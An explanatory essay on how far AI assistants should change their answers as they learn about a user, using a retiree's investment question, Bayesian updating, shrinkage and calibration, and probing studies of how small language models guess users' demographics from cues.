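# How much should an assistant's answers shift as it learns more about the user?

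## What does an assistant know about its user, and what in its answer can change?

Personalization means changing an answer because of something one knows or guesses about the person asking. Doctors and teachers do this, and now so do AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, and the companies behind them keep giving the models access to more information about each user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of people who took relationship advice from a chatbot, defines personalization to include what a system can infer about a user as well as what it holds on file.

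After a year of conversations, an assistant may have a record of a user's job, debts and dislikes. On the first day, it may have only a name, an age or a writing style, which mostly indicate what groups the user belongs to. Fitting an answer to those groups can help the user, but it can also stereotype them.

### How to invest 10,000 dollars

Suppose a user asks how to invest 10,000 dollars, and the assistant knows nothing else about her. A sensible answer gives advice that holds for nearly everyone: pay off high-interest debt, keep some cash for emergencies, put money needed within a few years somewhere safe, and put the rest into a low-fee, diversified fund. It also includes a question or two. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) lists income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing as things a helpful answer about money has to take into account. The list leaves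 out age, which matters mainly as a clue to the listed items.

Now she mentions that she is 68. Many people of that age have stopped earning, will soon draw on their savings and have less time to wait out a fall in the market. The assistant can reasonably suggest more bonds and cash, and ask when she will need the money. But it would be presumptuous to assume that she has retired, that losses frighten her or that online accounts confuse her. Some people of 68 work full time, and others are investing for a grandchild who will not touch the money for twenty years. It is better to make the advice conditional, by saying that a cautious mix makes sense if she expects to live on this money soon.

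Next she says that she is a retired engineer with a secure pension. If the pension covers her bills, losing money on a 10,000 dollar investment would not change her daily life, and most of the reason her age gave for caution no longer applies. The assistant can return to roughly the recommendation it would give a stranger, or perhaps a less cautious one. Her engineering background is weaker evidence. It suggests that she is probably comfortable with percentages and graphs, but not that she knows what a fund's expense ratio is. The assistant also still doesn't know whether her pension keeps pace with prices or whether anyone else depends on it.

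Finally, she says that she wants to take risks. The assistant already had her pension as evidence of how much she can afford to lose, and it now has evidence of how much she is willing to lose. A fund made up almost entirely of shares is now a reasonable suggestion, and her age adds very little. But the assistant could still go too far and suggest more risk than she wants. By "risk" she could mean a broad share fund, which can lose half its value in a bad stretch, or a single company's stock, which can go to zero. She has not said which, but the assistant could find out by asking one question.

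The recommendation turned cautious when the assistant learned she was 68, then swung back because the later information mostly replaced her age instead of adding to it. Probability theory can put numbers on each of these changes. A *group prior* is what one would expect of a person knowing only the groups they belong to. *Individuating evidence* is information about this particular person beyond group membership, such as what she said, chose or did. The distinction isn't sharp, because "engineer" is also a group, and even conclusions drawn from a pension depend on what is generally true of people who have one.

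Here, *stereotyping* means giving group membership more weight than the evidence about the individual warrants. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) similarly describes stereotypes as overgeneralizations about a person from a demographic group. Some philosophers use the word more broadly, to include judgments by group that may be accurate. By the definition used here, the same advice can be stereotyping at one time and not at another. An assistant that knows only that a user is 68 can fairly suggest a moderately cautious portfolio and give its reasons, but it is stereotyping her if it presses the same portfolio after she has described her pension and her wishes.

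### Where the information comes from

An assistant learns about its user most directly from what the user says in the conversation. Custom instructions, a standing text in which the user tells the assistant what to know and how to respond, are almost as direct. Memory builds up across conversations, often without the user asking for it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user told ChatGPT to keep from information that ChatGPT draws from old chats. For example, if a user once said they like Thai food, a later answer about lunch may mention it.

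The four main assistants all store information between conversations, but they keep different things. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, all as of autumn 2026, and on Microsoft's May 2026 privacy answers for the consumer version of Copilot.

| Assistant | What it can bring into a new chat | Sensitive traits |
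| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail, the name on the account | Can enter memory if the user shares them |
| Claude, from Anthropic | Topics saved during chats, on by default in the plans for individuals | Health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar topics stay out unless the user opts in |
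| Gemini, from Google | Instructions, past chats, connected apps, a rough location from the internet address or the account's home or work address | With memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats |
| Copilot, from Microsoft | Name, interests, goals and other details from chats, on by default where available | Microsoft designed Copilot never to personalize on age, gender, race, sexual orientation, health or politics |

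Suppose the investor mentioned her age and her old profession in March and asks about the 10,000 dollars in November. ChatGPT and Gemini may use both. Copilot should leave out her age, though it may keep her job. Claude routinely stores professional background; Anthropic does not name age among the sensitive topics, but its list is open-ended. So different products can draw on different information about her, even if she told them all the same things. Blocking a trait also doesn't fully hide it, since "retired engineer" alone makes an age above sixty likely.

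An assistant can learn more from a user's accounts than from anything she is likely to type. Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, though these connections stay off until the user turns them on (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Google is now extending this to AI Mode, its conversational search. Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, announced opt-in links to Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app on November 23, and Wallet comes first, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*. For a question about money, the richest source is the user's bank. Since June 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro users in the United States have been able to link their financial accounts, which OpenAI says gives the model access to balances, transactions, investments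 and debts. OpenAI stores what users add about their goals and obligations separately, as "financial memories". Claude can also link to financial accounts, but once a chat has used that link, Anthropic intends nothing from the chat to enter memory.

An assistant often stores a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Microsoft says that Copilot saves inferences from chats, such as the user's job role, as memories. In one arm of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn each participant's questionnaire into a persona, a short description for the chatbot to use. A score of four out of five became the phrase "often stays on task". A model that later reads this phrase cannot tell whether it rests on one answer or fifty, so it can treat a guess as a fact. Users can catch some of these errors. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that Gemini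 now sorts what it has stored under headings such as background, relationships and work, and lets people edit or delete the entries. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalized answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

Cues are harder to inspect. A *cue* is anything in the input that carries information about the user, from a stated age to a turn of phrase. Names and dialect are the obvious examples. Neplenbroek and colleagues also used favourite foods and drinks, hobbies and character traits that stereotypes tie to a group, such as miso soup, beer or trips to the mall. In *implicit personalization*, a model guesses an unstated trait from cues like these and changes its answer accordingly. In one of the study's test conversations, a man's talk about clothing design led Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, to treat him as a woman.

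No settings page lists the guesses an assistant makes from cues such as a user's dialect. Google lets users switch Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, which keeps the assistant from using past chats, standing instructions and connected apps. The assistant can still pick up the user's dialect from the message itself.

Neplenbroek and colleagues hold that a model should keep a fairly neutral picture of the user until the user states a trait, even when the conversation fits a stereotype. This rule has obvious appeal for race or gender, but it is harder to follow when the same words state a relevant fact and suggest a stereotype. If the investor writes that her late husband always handled their savings, any good adviser would take that into account, perhaps by explaining more and asking what other accounts exist. Her words also invite guesses about her age and her ability with numbers,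 which the adviser should ignore.

### What can change in an answer

Most obviously, the assistant can change its recommendation, such as which fund to choose, how much to hold in shares, or whether to invest at all before paying off a loan. The facts themselves should not change. The past returns of the stock market are the same for a user of 28 and a user of 68. But the answer can properly include different facts for different users. In the United States, for example, people may pay into an individual retirement account, a common tax-sheltered way to save, only if they or their spouse have earnings from work. An answer to a stranger could put that rule in a footnote, but an answer to someone who has retired should put it first. Less visibly, personalization can also affect which facts the assistant finds. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word its web searches, and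 a different search can return different material.

An assistant can change the level of explanation and the tone of an answer without changing the recommendation. An engineer might want the range of possible outcomes, while another user wants a single example. Presumption often shows first in the tone. For example, an assistant can recommend the right fund to a 68-year-old woman and still address her as though she knew nothing about money.

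Warnings can also change with the user. An assistant may give an older user paragraphs about fraud that a younger user asking the same question would never see. A one-sentence warning may be worth including, since it takes little time to read and the loss it guards against can be large, but a long one is condescending. Similarly, once the investor has said she wants risk, one clear statement of what she could lose is useful, but repeating it after every suggestion second-guesses her decision.

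The last part is effort, meaning how long, detailed and careful the answer is. Unlike changes in the other parts, a change in effort is hardly ever noticeable to the user, because she sees only her own answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model gave longer and more detailed responses to users it inferred were men than to users it inferred were women. The second group would have got less help even if every fact and recommendation in their answers had been sound.

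### Too little change and too much

An assistant that changes its answers too little gives everyone the answer for an average person. In an example OpenAI published as an advertisement, ChatGPT answers a request for help with saving a little more, once without access to the user's accounts and once with it. The general answer lists food and delivery, subscriptions and impulse purchases as the usual places to save. But subscriptions are a minor expense for this user, who had spent about 1,450 dollars since February on transport, which the general answer never mentions. The general answer was a reasonable guess about people at large but fitted this user badly.

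The personal version has its own weakness, which is that real data about a person can make an answer seem more precise than its reasoning justifies. It reports about 1,620 dollars spent on dining between February 1 and May 9, or roughly 500 a month, and then says that a monthly cap of 450 will save 150 to 250 dollars. On those figures, the saving would be closer to 50.

Too little change can also mean failing to act on what the user has plainly said. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. That is a large gain, but it still leaves many misses. The measure also seems one-sided, because an assistant that suggested Thai food for every lunch to a user who likes it might score well.

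An assistant that changes its answers too much treats a guess about the user as knowledge. Google's own examples show how this happens. Woodward describes a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when it is the son who plays. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) adds a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a birthday present for a brother. In both cases, the assistant would draw a false conclusion about the user from an accurate record.

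In other examples from the same paper, the assistant is right about the user but guesses, without support, that what it knows should determine its answer to the current request. A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee. Another, who has a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks. Better information about users would not prevent this error, and might create more opportunities for it.

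An assistant can make both errors at once. Venkatachary describes a user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Gemini has given too much weight to its old inference and too little to the user's correction. An assistant that kept offering bonds to the retired engineer after she had asked for risk would make both errors too.

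## How far would an ideal reasoner move?

Judging whether an assistant changed its answer too much or too little requires knowing how much it should have changed. Statisticians and economists usually take their standard from an ideal reasoner, who assigns a probability to every claim and revises it without error as evidence arrives. No person or language model reasons this way, but the ideal makes it possible to compute the right amount of change, at least in cases simple enough to write down.

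### Bayes' rule

The ideal reasoner revises beliefs by a rule that carries the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis about the user, and E is a new piece of evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

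Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of users aged 68 want a portfolio made up mostly of shares. The investor says that market ups and downs don't bother her. Among users her age, 60% of those who want mostly shares would say this, and 15% of the rest would. The assistant should then expect to hear it from 24% of users her age (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15). Once she says it, the probability that she wants mostly shares rises from 20% to 50% (0.12 / 0.24).

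Now a 30-year-old says the same thing. Half of users that age want mostly shares, and the 60% and 15% are as before, so the probability rises from 50% to 80%. The assistant reaches a different probability for each user, but the words multiplied the odds by four both times, from 1:4 to 1:1 for the older user and from 1:1 to 4:1 for the younger one. That factor is the likelihood ratio, 60% divided by 15%, and it measures how strong a piece of evidence is.

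Most cues are far weaker. If 12% of people who want mostly shares mention sailing, and 10% of everyone else do, the ratio is 1.2, and a mention of sailing should raise the assistant's estimate from 20% to 23%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. An adviser with this habit would give too much weight to the sailing and too little to what the investor says outright.

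An ideal reasoner also keeps track of every open possibility instead of settling on the most likely one. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built such a reasoner for a toy problem. It starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price as equally likely. In each round, it recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, sees which one the traveller picks, and updates the probability of each set. On new flights, it chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. So even a reasoner that updates perfectly makes many wrong recommendations when it has little evidence, and a wrong guess about a user doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad.

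### From the group average to the person

Risk tolerance comes in degrees, so put it on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistant has a group average and perhaps a few statements from the user, and wants the best estimate of where she stands. If both the spread of people and the noise in what they say follow the bell curve, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = w × (average of the person's own signals) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

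w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here *n* is the number of signals, such as statements or choices. The spread within the group, τ (tau), is the standard deviation of its members' true values around the group mean. The noise, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of a single signal around the person's true value, and it arises because people misspeak, exaggerate and answer according to mood. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. Statisticians call the pull towards the group mean *shrinkage*.

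In this example, two groups of equal size, A and B, have means of 4 and 6. The spread within each group is 2, as is the noise in each statement. A user's statements average 8. The table gives the estimate for a user from each group, along with the remaining uncertainty as a standard deviation.

| Statements | Weight *w* | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Remaining uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
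| 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 7.84 | 7.92 | 0.4 |

Before the user makes a statement, the assistant knows only their group. One statement halves the gap between the two estimates, and after four the gap is down to 0.4. The group's influence fades quickly, but an ideal reasoner who hears the same words from an A and a B will keep treating them very slightly differently for a long time.

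The weight *w* depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance (the standard deviation squared). Cook (2026) explains in *Posterior mean* that the new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the data, each weighted by its precision. The group mean has a precision of 1/τ², and *n* statements together have a precision of n/σ². Dividing the statements' precision by the total gives *w*. In the example, both τ² and σ² are 4, so the group mean counts as much as one statement from the user. If the standard deviation of the statements doubled, the group mean would count as much as four statements.

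Yes-or-no choices work much the same way. Suppose members of a group pick the riskier of two options 30% of the time, and this prior counts as much as ten observed choices. If a user then picks the riskier option in four cases out of five, or 80% of the time, the estimate for her is (3 + 4) / (10 + 5), or 47%. It stays closer to the group's rate than to her own because she has made only five choices.

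Insurers have used this arithmetic for a century. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Credibility theory* traces it to A. W. Whitney, who proposed in 1918 that a customer's premium should be a weighted average of that customer's own claims and the average for all customers. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the modern version, in which the weight on the customer's record is n / (n + K), where K is the noise variance divided by the variance between customers. This weight is the same as *w*, with K = σ²/τ². When the drivers in a class are nearly identical, K is large and one driver's bad year is mostly bad luck. The more the drivers differ, the smaller K is and the more an insurer can learn about a driver from a bad year. Even when the data don't follow a bell curve, the formula gives the best estimate among all rules that make the estimate a linear function of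 the person's average.

In this scheme the weight approaches 1 but never reaches it. Actuaries also have an older method, in which the weight becomes exactly 1 once a customer has enough claims on record, and the class average is then ignored. Ignoring the group makes little difference after 24 statements in the example, changing the estimate by at most 0.16. So "forget the group once you know the person" is a good approximation to ideal reasoning, provided that the assistant really does know the person.

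The weight an ideal reasoner gives to a user's statements depends partly on how independent they are. If she makes four statements in one anxious evening, her mood affects all of them, and averaging does not remove its effect. Suppose half of the noise variance is common to everything she says that evening. The weight after four statements is then 0.62 instead of 0.8, and more statements that evening can never raise it above 0.67. An assistant that treats each message as independent will overestimate how well it knows her. The formula also assumes a fixed true value, so it can give old signals too much weight when people's circumstances change.

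Noise can also differ between groups. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) built on a model that Edmund Phelps had published in 1972 to study employers who judge applicants by a test score and by group. If the test measures one group less reliably, a rational employer gives less weight to that group's individual scores. The same could happen to an assistant that understands one dialect less well than another. Suppose both groups have a mean of 5, and the noise is 2 for the familiar dialect and 4 for the unfamiliar one. Even with no false belief about either group, the assistant would then move its estimate to 6.5 after a statement of 8 from a speaker of the familiar dialect, but only to 5.6 after the same statement from a speaker of the unfamiliar one.

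Unusual people face a further disadvantage. Aigner and Cain point out that two workers with the same true ability will on average get different estimates if their groups have different means. In the risk example, people whose true tolerance is 8 get an average estimate of 6 after one statement if they belong to A, and 7 if they belong to B. Both estimates are too low, and the error is larger for the As because they are further from their group's average. These estimates are still the best available, because among all the As whom the assistant places at 6, the true average is 6. Shrinkage reduces the overall error but produces predictable errors about atypical members, and whether that is fair to them is a moral question.

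Better evidence reduces this problem. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) extends Aigner and Cain's model to decisions such as admissions. It finds that when signals are more informative, scores follow true ability more closely and cluster less around group means. An assistant can get better evidence by asking a good question. One answer with half the usual noise gets a weight of 0.8, as much as four ordinary statements combined.

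### What coherence rules out

All of these estimates depend on facts that an assistant may not have, such as the true mean of a group. But some errors are visible without any such facts, because the beliefs don't fit together. The simplest check uses the law of total probability. If every user belongs to either A or B, then

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | B) × P(B)

An ideal reasoner's belief before learning a user's group is the average of the beliefs it would hold after learning it, weighted by the probability of each group. The same is true of estimates. If groups A and B are equally common and their estimates are 4 and 6, the estimate for a stranger must be 5. If 70% of users were in A, it would have to be 4.6. An assistant that estimates 5 for a stranger, 4 for someone in A and 4.5 for someone in B must be wrong somewhere, whatever the facts are, because learning the group would lower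 its estimate no matter which group it was.

The weights on the two groups change once the user has said something. After one statement of 8, the estimate is 6 for an A and 7 for a B. Members of B are about twice as likely to make such a statement, so the probability that this user is a B rises from 50% to 68%. If her group is unknown, the right estimate is therefore about 6.7, rather than the 6.5 that equal weights would give. Her statement is both direct evidence of her risk tolerance and a cue to her group. Using that cue is the legitimate form of implicit personalization, and its effect is modest, adding less than 0.2 to the estimate.

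Checking a real assistant this way is more complicated, because a user who volunteers that she is 68 reveals both her age and that she thinks it is relevant. People who mention their age in a question about investing may be more worried about it than others of the same age. The law holds when the assistant learns only which group the user belongs to, but a user's remark about her group can reveal more than that.

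The same reasoning applies to evidence that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose the assistant is about to ask the investor with a 20% chance of wanting mostly shares whether ups and downs bother her. There is a 24% chance that she will say no, which would raise the probability that she wants mostly shares to 50%, and a 76% chance that she won't, which would lower it to 10.5%. The weighted average of the two is still 20%. This is true of any question, because the present belief is always the weighted average of the beliefs that might follow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. If the assistant expects its estimate to rise on average, it should therefore have raised it already.

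The table is consistent with the martingale property, even though the estimate for an A climbs from 4 to 6 to 7.2. Only someone who knew in advance that she would keep saying 8 could have predicted the climb. Other As will say 2 or 3, and the average estimate across all As stays at 4. The property rules out drift that doesn't depend on what users say, such as an assistant's picture of its users growing more cautious, on average, the longer they chat. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turned the property into a test of whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its next change, and found violations in models including OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024.

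In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive limits on how far beliefs should move, as well as in which direction. A Bayesian who gives something a 5% chance will end up certain of it only 5% of the time. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. In general, an ideal reasoner's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

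For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin comes up tails, the belief drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it comes up heads, the belief rises to 50%, then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. A reasoner who keeps changing its mind without becoming more certain is therefore probably reacting to noise. Augenblick and Rabin found that over three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events moved their beliefs about 20% more than they should have, on average. An assistant would have the same fault if it judged the investor to be reckless one day and too cautious the next, and was still unsure the day after.

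### Good predictions vary less than people do

Coherent beliefs can still be wrong. Predictions are *calibrated* if they match the truth on average at each level. For example, among all the users an assistant places at 6, the true average is 6. Calibrated predictions must therefore vary less than the people they describe.

The proof is short. Write θ (theta) for a user's true value and *p* for the prediction. If the predictions are calibrated, then θ equals *p* plus an error that averages zero at every level of *p*. Such an error is uncorrelated with *p*, so the covariance of θ and *p* (a measure of how far they vary together) is simply the variance of *p*. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

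correlation = Var(p) / (SD(θ) × SD(p)) = SD(p) / SD(θ)

The right-hand side is the spread ratio, the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the people. For calibrated predictions, it equals the correlation between predictions and truth. In the example with groups A and B, the whole population has a standard deviation of 2.24. An assistant that knows only the group predicts 4 for half the users and 6 for the rest, so its predictions have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio and the correlation are therefore both 0.45. Both rise to 0.77 with one statement from each user and to 0.92 with four. Aigner and Cain's model contains the same relation, since its weight on the test score equals the squared correlation between score and skill.

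So if an assistant knows little about its users, its guesses about them should be similar. Vivid, varied portraits based on names and hobbies would be a sign of overconfidence. But an assistant's best guesses don't show how much real people vary, because good guesses leave out everything the assistant doesn't know.

The *calibration slope* puts a number on how far predictions move. One plots true values against predictions and fits a straight line, whose slope is

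slope = Cov(θ, p) / Var(p) = correlation × SD(θ) / SD(p)

Calibrated predictions have a slope of 1. If an assistant doubles each prediction's distance from the average, the covariance doubles and the variance quadruples, so the slope falls to 0.5. If it halves each distance, the slope rises to 2. A slope below 1 means the predictions moved too far, and a slope above 1 means they didn't move far enough. Within group A, an assistant that took each user's first statement at face value would have a slope of 0.5.

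An assistant can stereotype and still have a slope close to 1, though. Suppose an assistant believes the group means are 3.5 and 6.5 when they are really 4 and 6, and gives the user's first statement a weight of 0.25 when it should be 0.5. This assistant is stereotyping, because it exaggerates the difference between the groups and gives too little weight to what the individual says. Yet its slope over the whole population is 0.99, because the two errors almost cancel. Within either group the slope is 2, which exposes the second error. Any test for stereotyping should therefore measure the slope within each group as well as across the population.

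### From belief to recommendation

An assistant usually gives a user a recommendation rather than an estimate of her risk tolerance. The recommendation can stay the same when the belief behind it changes, or change sharply when the belief barely does.

We can score each mistake by the harm it does, again with invented numbers. Recommending mostly shares to someone who doesn't want them scores 3, because she may panic and sell in a slump. Recommending a cautious mix to someone who wants shares scores 1, because she misses out on returns. If *p* is the probability that she wants mostly shares, recommending them has an expected harm of 3 × (1 − *p*), and recommending the cautious mix has an expected harm of *p*. Shares are the better recommendation only when *p* is above 75%. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

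An assistant facing these stakes would give the same cautious advice at 20% and 60%, but opposite advice at 74% and 76%. Someone who saw only its advice would wrongly conclude that it had ignored strong evidence in the first case and overreacted to weak evidence in the second. Judging how well an assistant updates therefore requires knowing either its beliefs or the stakes it is working with. Two users can also deserve different advice based on the same belief if one has more to lose.

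Hedging makes the change in advice less abrupt. Suppose the assistant can also recommend a balanced fund that suits nobody perfectly and has a penalty of 0.4 for either kind of investor. At 50%, the expected penalty is 0.5 for the cautious mix and 1.5 for mostly shares, so the balanced fund is the best choice, as it is from 40% up to about 87%. When the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the recommendation and what the user wants, the best recommendation matches the estimate of what the user wants, so advice changes as smoothly as belief does. But hedging only helps when a compromise is acceptable, and a traveller who wants either a window or an aisle seat gains nothing from a middle seat.

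The assistant can also ask the investor directly. Before she has said anything about risk, *p* is 20% and the best choice is the cautious mix, with an expected penalty of 0.2. Asking "Do you want this money mostly in shares?" would let the assistant get the recommendation right every time, assuming she knows the answer and gives it truthfully, so the question is worth 0.2. If the time and patience she needs to read and answer it count as a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should ask.

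The vaguer question about ups and downs is worth much less. Her reply has a 24% chance of raising *p* to 50%, where the balanced fund is best, with an expected loss of 0.4. Otherwise *p* would fall to 10.5%, and the cautious mix would have an expected loss of 0.105. The average is 0.176, only 0.024 lower than if the assistant asked nothing, which is too little to justify the effort of answering. A question has value in this calculation only if some reply to it would change the recommendation.

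A question is most valuable when the assistant is unsure and a mistake would be serious. Once the investor has remarked that ups and downs don't bother her, the direct question is worth 0.4, twice what it was worth before. But in a group where only 2% want mostly shares, it is worth 0.02, and by this arithmetic the assistant shouldn't ask. Not asking spares 98% of users a needless question, but the other 2% get advice that doesn't suit them until they object.

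If they don't object, the assistant may never find out. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, surveys economic models of this kind of learning trap, in which an employer's early beliefs about a group limit what the employer later learns about its members. In one model, by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, early discrimination corrects itself when employers learn from good news about a worker's skill, and spirals when they learn from bad news. The calculation above includes only the benefit to the present conversation, so it undervalues questions whose answers would improve later conversations.

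### Which group?

The investor is 68, but she is also a retired engineer, a woman, a pensioner and perhaps a sailor. Each of these groups has its own average, and the shrinkage formula uses only one. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the *reference class problem*. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but an English person with consumption can't tell from them whether to go.

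Many philosophers thought the reference class problem arose only for those who define probability as a frequency within a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the main rival accounts face versions of it, at least if they are informative enough to guide decisions. Hájek separates two problems. The first is what the true probability for this person is. Hájek thinks this problem disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional on something, so that there is one probability given that she is 68, another given that she was an engineer, and no further fact about which is *the* probability. The second is which of these probabilities to act on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

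The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when classes are nested, since figures for engineers of 68 are a better guide than figures for everyone of 68, but it fails when classes only overlap. Suppose that 40% of all adults want mostly shares, against 20% of those aged 68 and 60% of engineers, and nobody has figures for engineers of 68. If age and profession are independent pieces of evidence about what people want, Bayes' rule combines them and gives 36%. But they may not be independent, because engineers may keep their appetite for risk as they age, or lose it faster than others. The assistant can't tell without data on older engineers.

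Shrinkage can make use of scarce data on a narrow class. OpenActTexts describes insurers doing this with classes of customer, pulling the average of a small class towards the average of all classes. Suppose the mean risk tolerance at 68 is 4, and a survey happens to include five engineers of that age, who average 7. If individuals within such a subgroup have a standard deviation of 2 and the means of subgroups a standard deviation of 1, the right estimate for older engineers is about 5.7. The assistant can therefore use both the broad class and the narrow one, giving the narrow one more weight when it has more data. Statistical criteria can also help it choose the classes. A blog at the University of Kent discusses Edward Cheng's 2009 proposal that courts compare reference classes by Akaike's information criterion, a score that improves with a model's fit to the data and worsens with its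 complexity.

None of these methods produces the list of candidate groups. Onuchic notes that the economic theories barely explain why people are treated differently based on some traits and not others, and that most models adopt the categories that history has made prominent. An assistant that learned from human writing is likely to inherit them too. The class "people whose pension covers their bills" does not come to mind as readily as age, sex or race, though it is surely the better guide to how much risk the investor can afford.

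An assistant with millions of users is better placed than a single adviser to test ways of grouping people. If two groupings lead to very different predictions for many users, one can collect the cases where they disagree and see which came closer to the truth. This eliminates bad groupings, though it doesn't determine the right probability for any single user. The choice of grouping also matters less as a user says more. If one grouping puts her at 4 and another at 6, the estimates differ by two points before she has said anything, and by less than half a point after four independent statements.

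## What do models do with a few cues about the user?

A language model gets its expectations about people from its training text, not from a table of group averages, and it can act on them without stating them. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a cue leads the model to infer something about the user and whether the answer changes. A model may infer that the investor is about 70 and still give her the same advice as anyone else, or it may change its advice because of how she writes without inferring anything about who she is.

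### From cue to guess

Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for the guess inside the model. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user says hello and then asks for advice in six rounds, each about a single item such as a food or a hobby. Some users begin by stating their age, gender, race or social class, and others don't. The items in a conversation are either neutral, such as bread, or all stereotypical of one group. The researchers ran the conversations with three small models from 2024 whose internal workings can be inspected (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B).

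A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and returns a label, here a demographic group or "no information". The researchers trained their probes on users' opening messages, for which they knew the right label, and then applied them later in the conversation. When users stated no race, the probe labelled Gemma's users Asian 7.4% of the time if they asked about neutral items and 98.8% of the time if they asked about stereotypically Asian ones. For Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%.

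These percentages count conversations and don't measure how sure the model was. If a model assigned each of these users a 51% chance of being Asian, the probe could still return "Asian" every time. A confident guess might be justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 7% of users are Asian and that each item is twice as popular with them as with everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a user who mentions six independent items would then be 83% likely to be Asian, though few real users mention six stereotypical items in a row.

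Errors are harder to excuse in the conversations where the items clashed with the user's own introduction. Once a user has said that he is a man, his hobbies should have almost no effect on the guess. Yet the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma did worse for several groups, including white and non-binary users. For these groups, its probe returned the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in 24% to 39%. Forgetting could explain some of these errors, since OLMo's probe stopped returning many users' stated ages even when the items were neutral. But it doesn't explain Llama's errors well, because Llama kept over 90% of stated traits to the end of neutral conversations.

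Probes can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. They can also give wrong results on text unlike their training examples. As neutral conversations went on, the probes on Gemma and Llama became more likely to label users of unstated age as children, for no obvious reason.

An auditor who only asks a model direct questions can miss its guesses about the user. When a simulated user asked "What is my race?" after a conversation containing stereotypical cues, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian items asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

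Smaller cues can have an effect too. An informal experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, changed one feature at a time in 48 everyday messages. Adding a single emoji flipped the probe's gender label in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the estimate of the user's education, while British spelling had almost no effect. The model also leaned towards "male" by default, with the probe putting a neutral message at 94% male. Adding "as a mum of three" only lowered that to about 50%. That phrase nearly settles the user's gender, so by Bayes' rule it should have multiplied the odds of "female" by hundreds, but it multiplied them by about 16. This is one phrase in one small model, but the result resembles the human habit of underreacting to strong signals.

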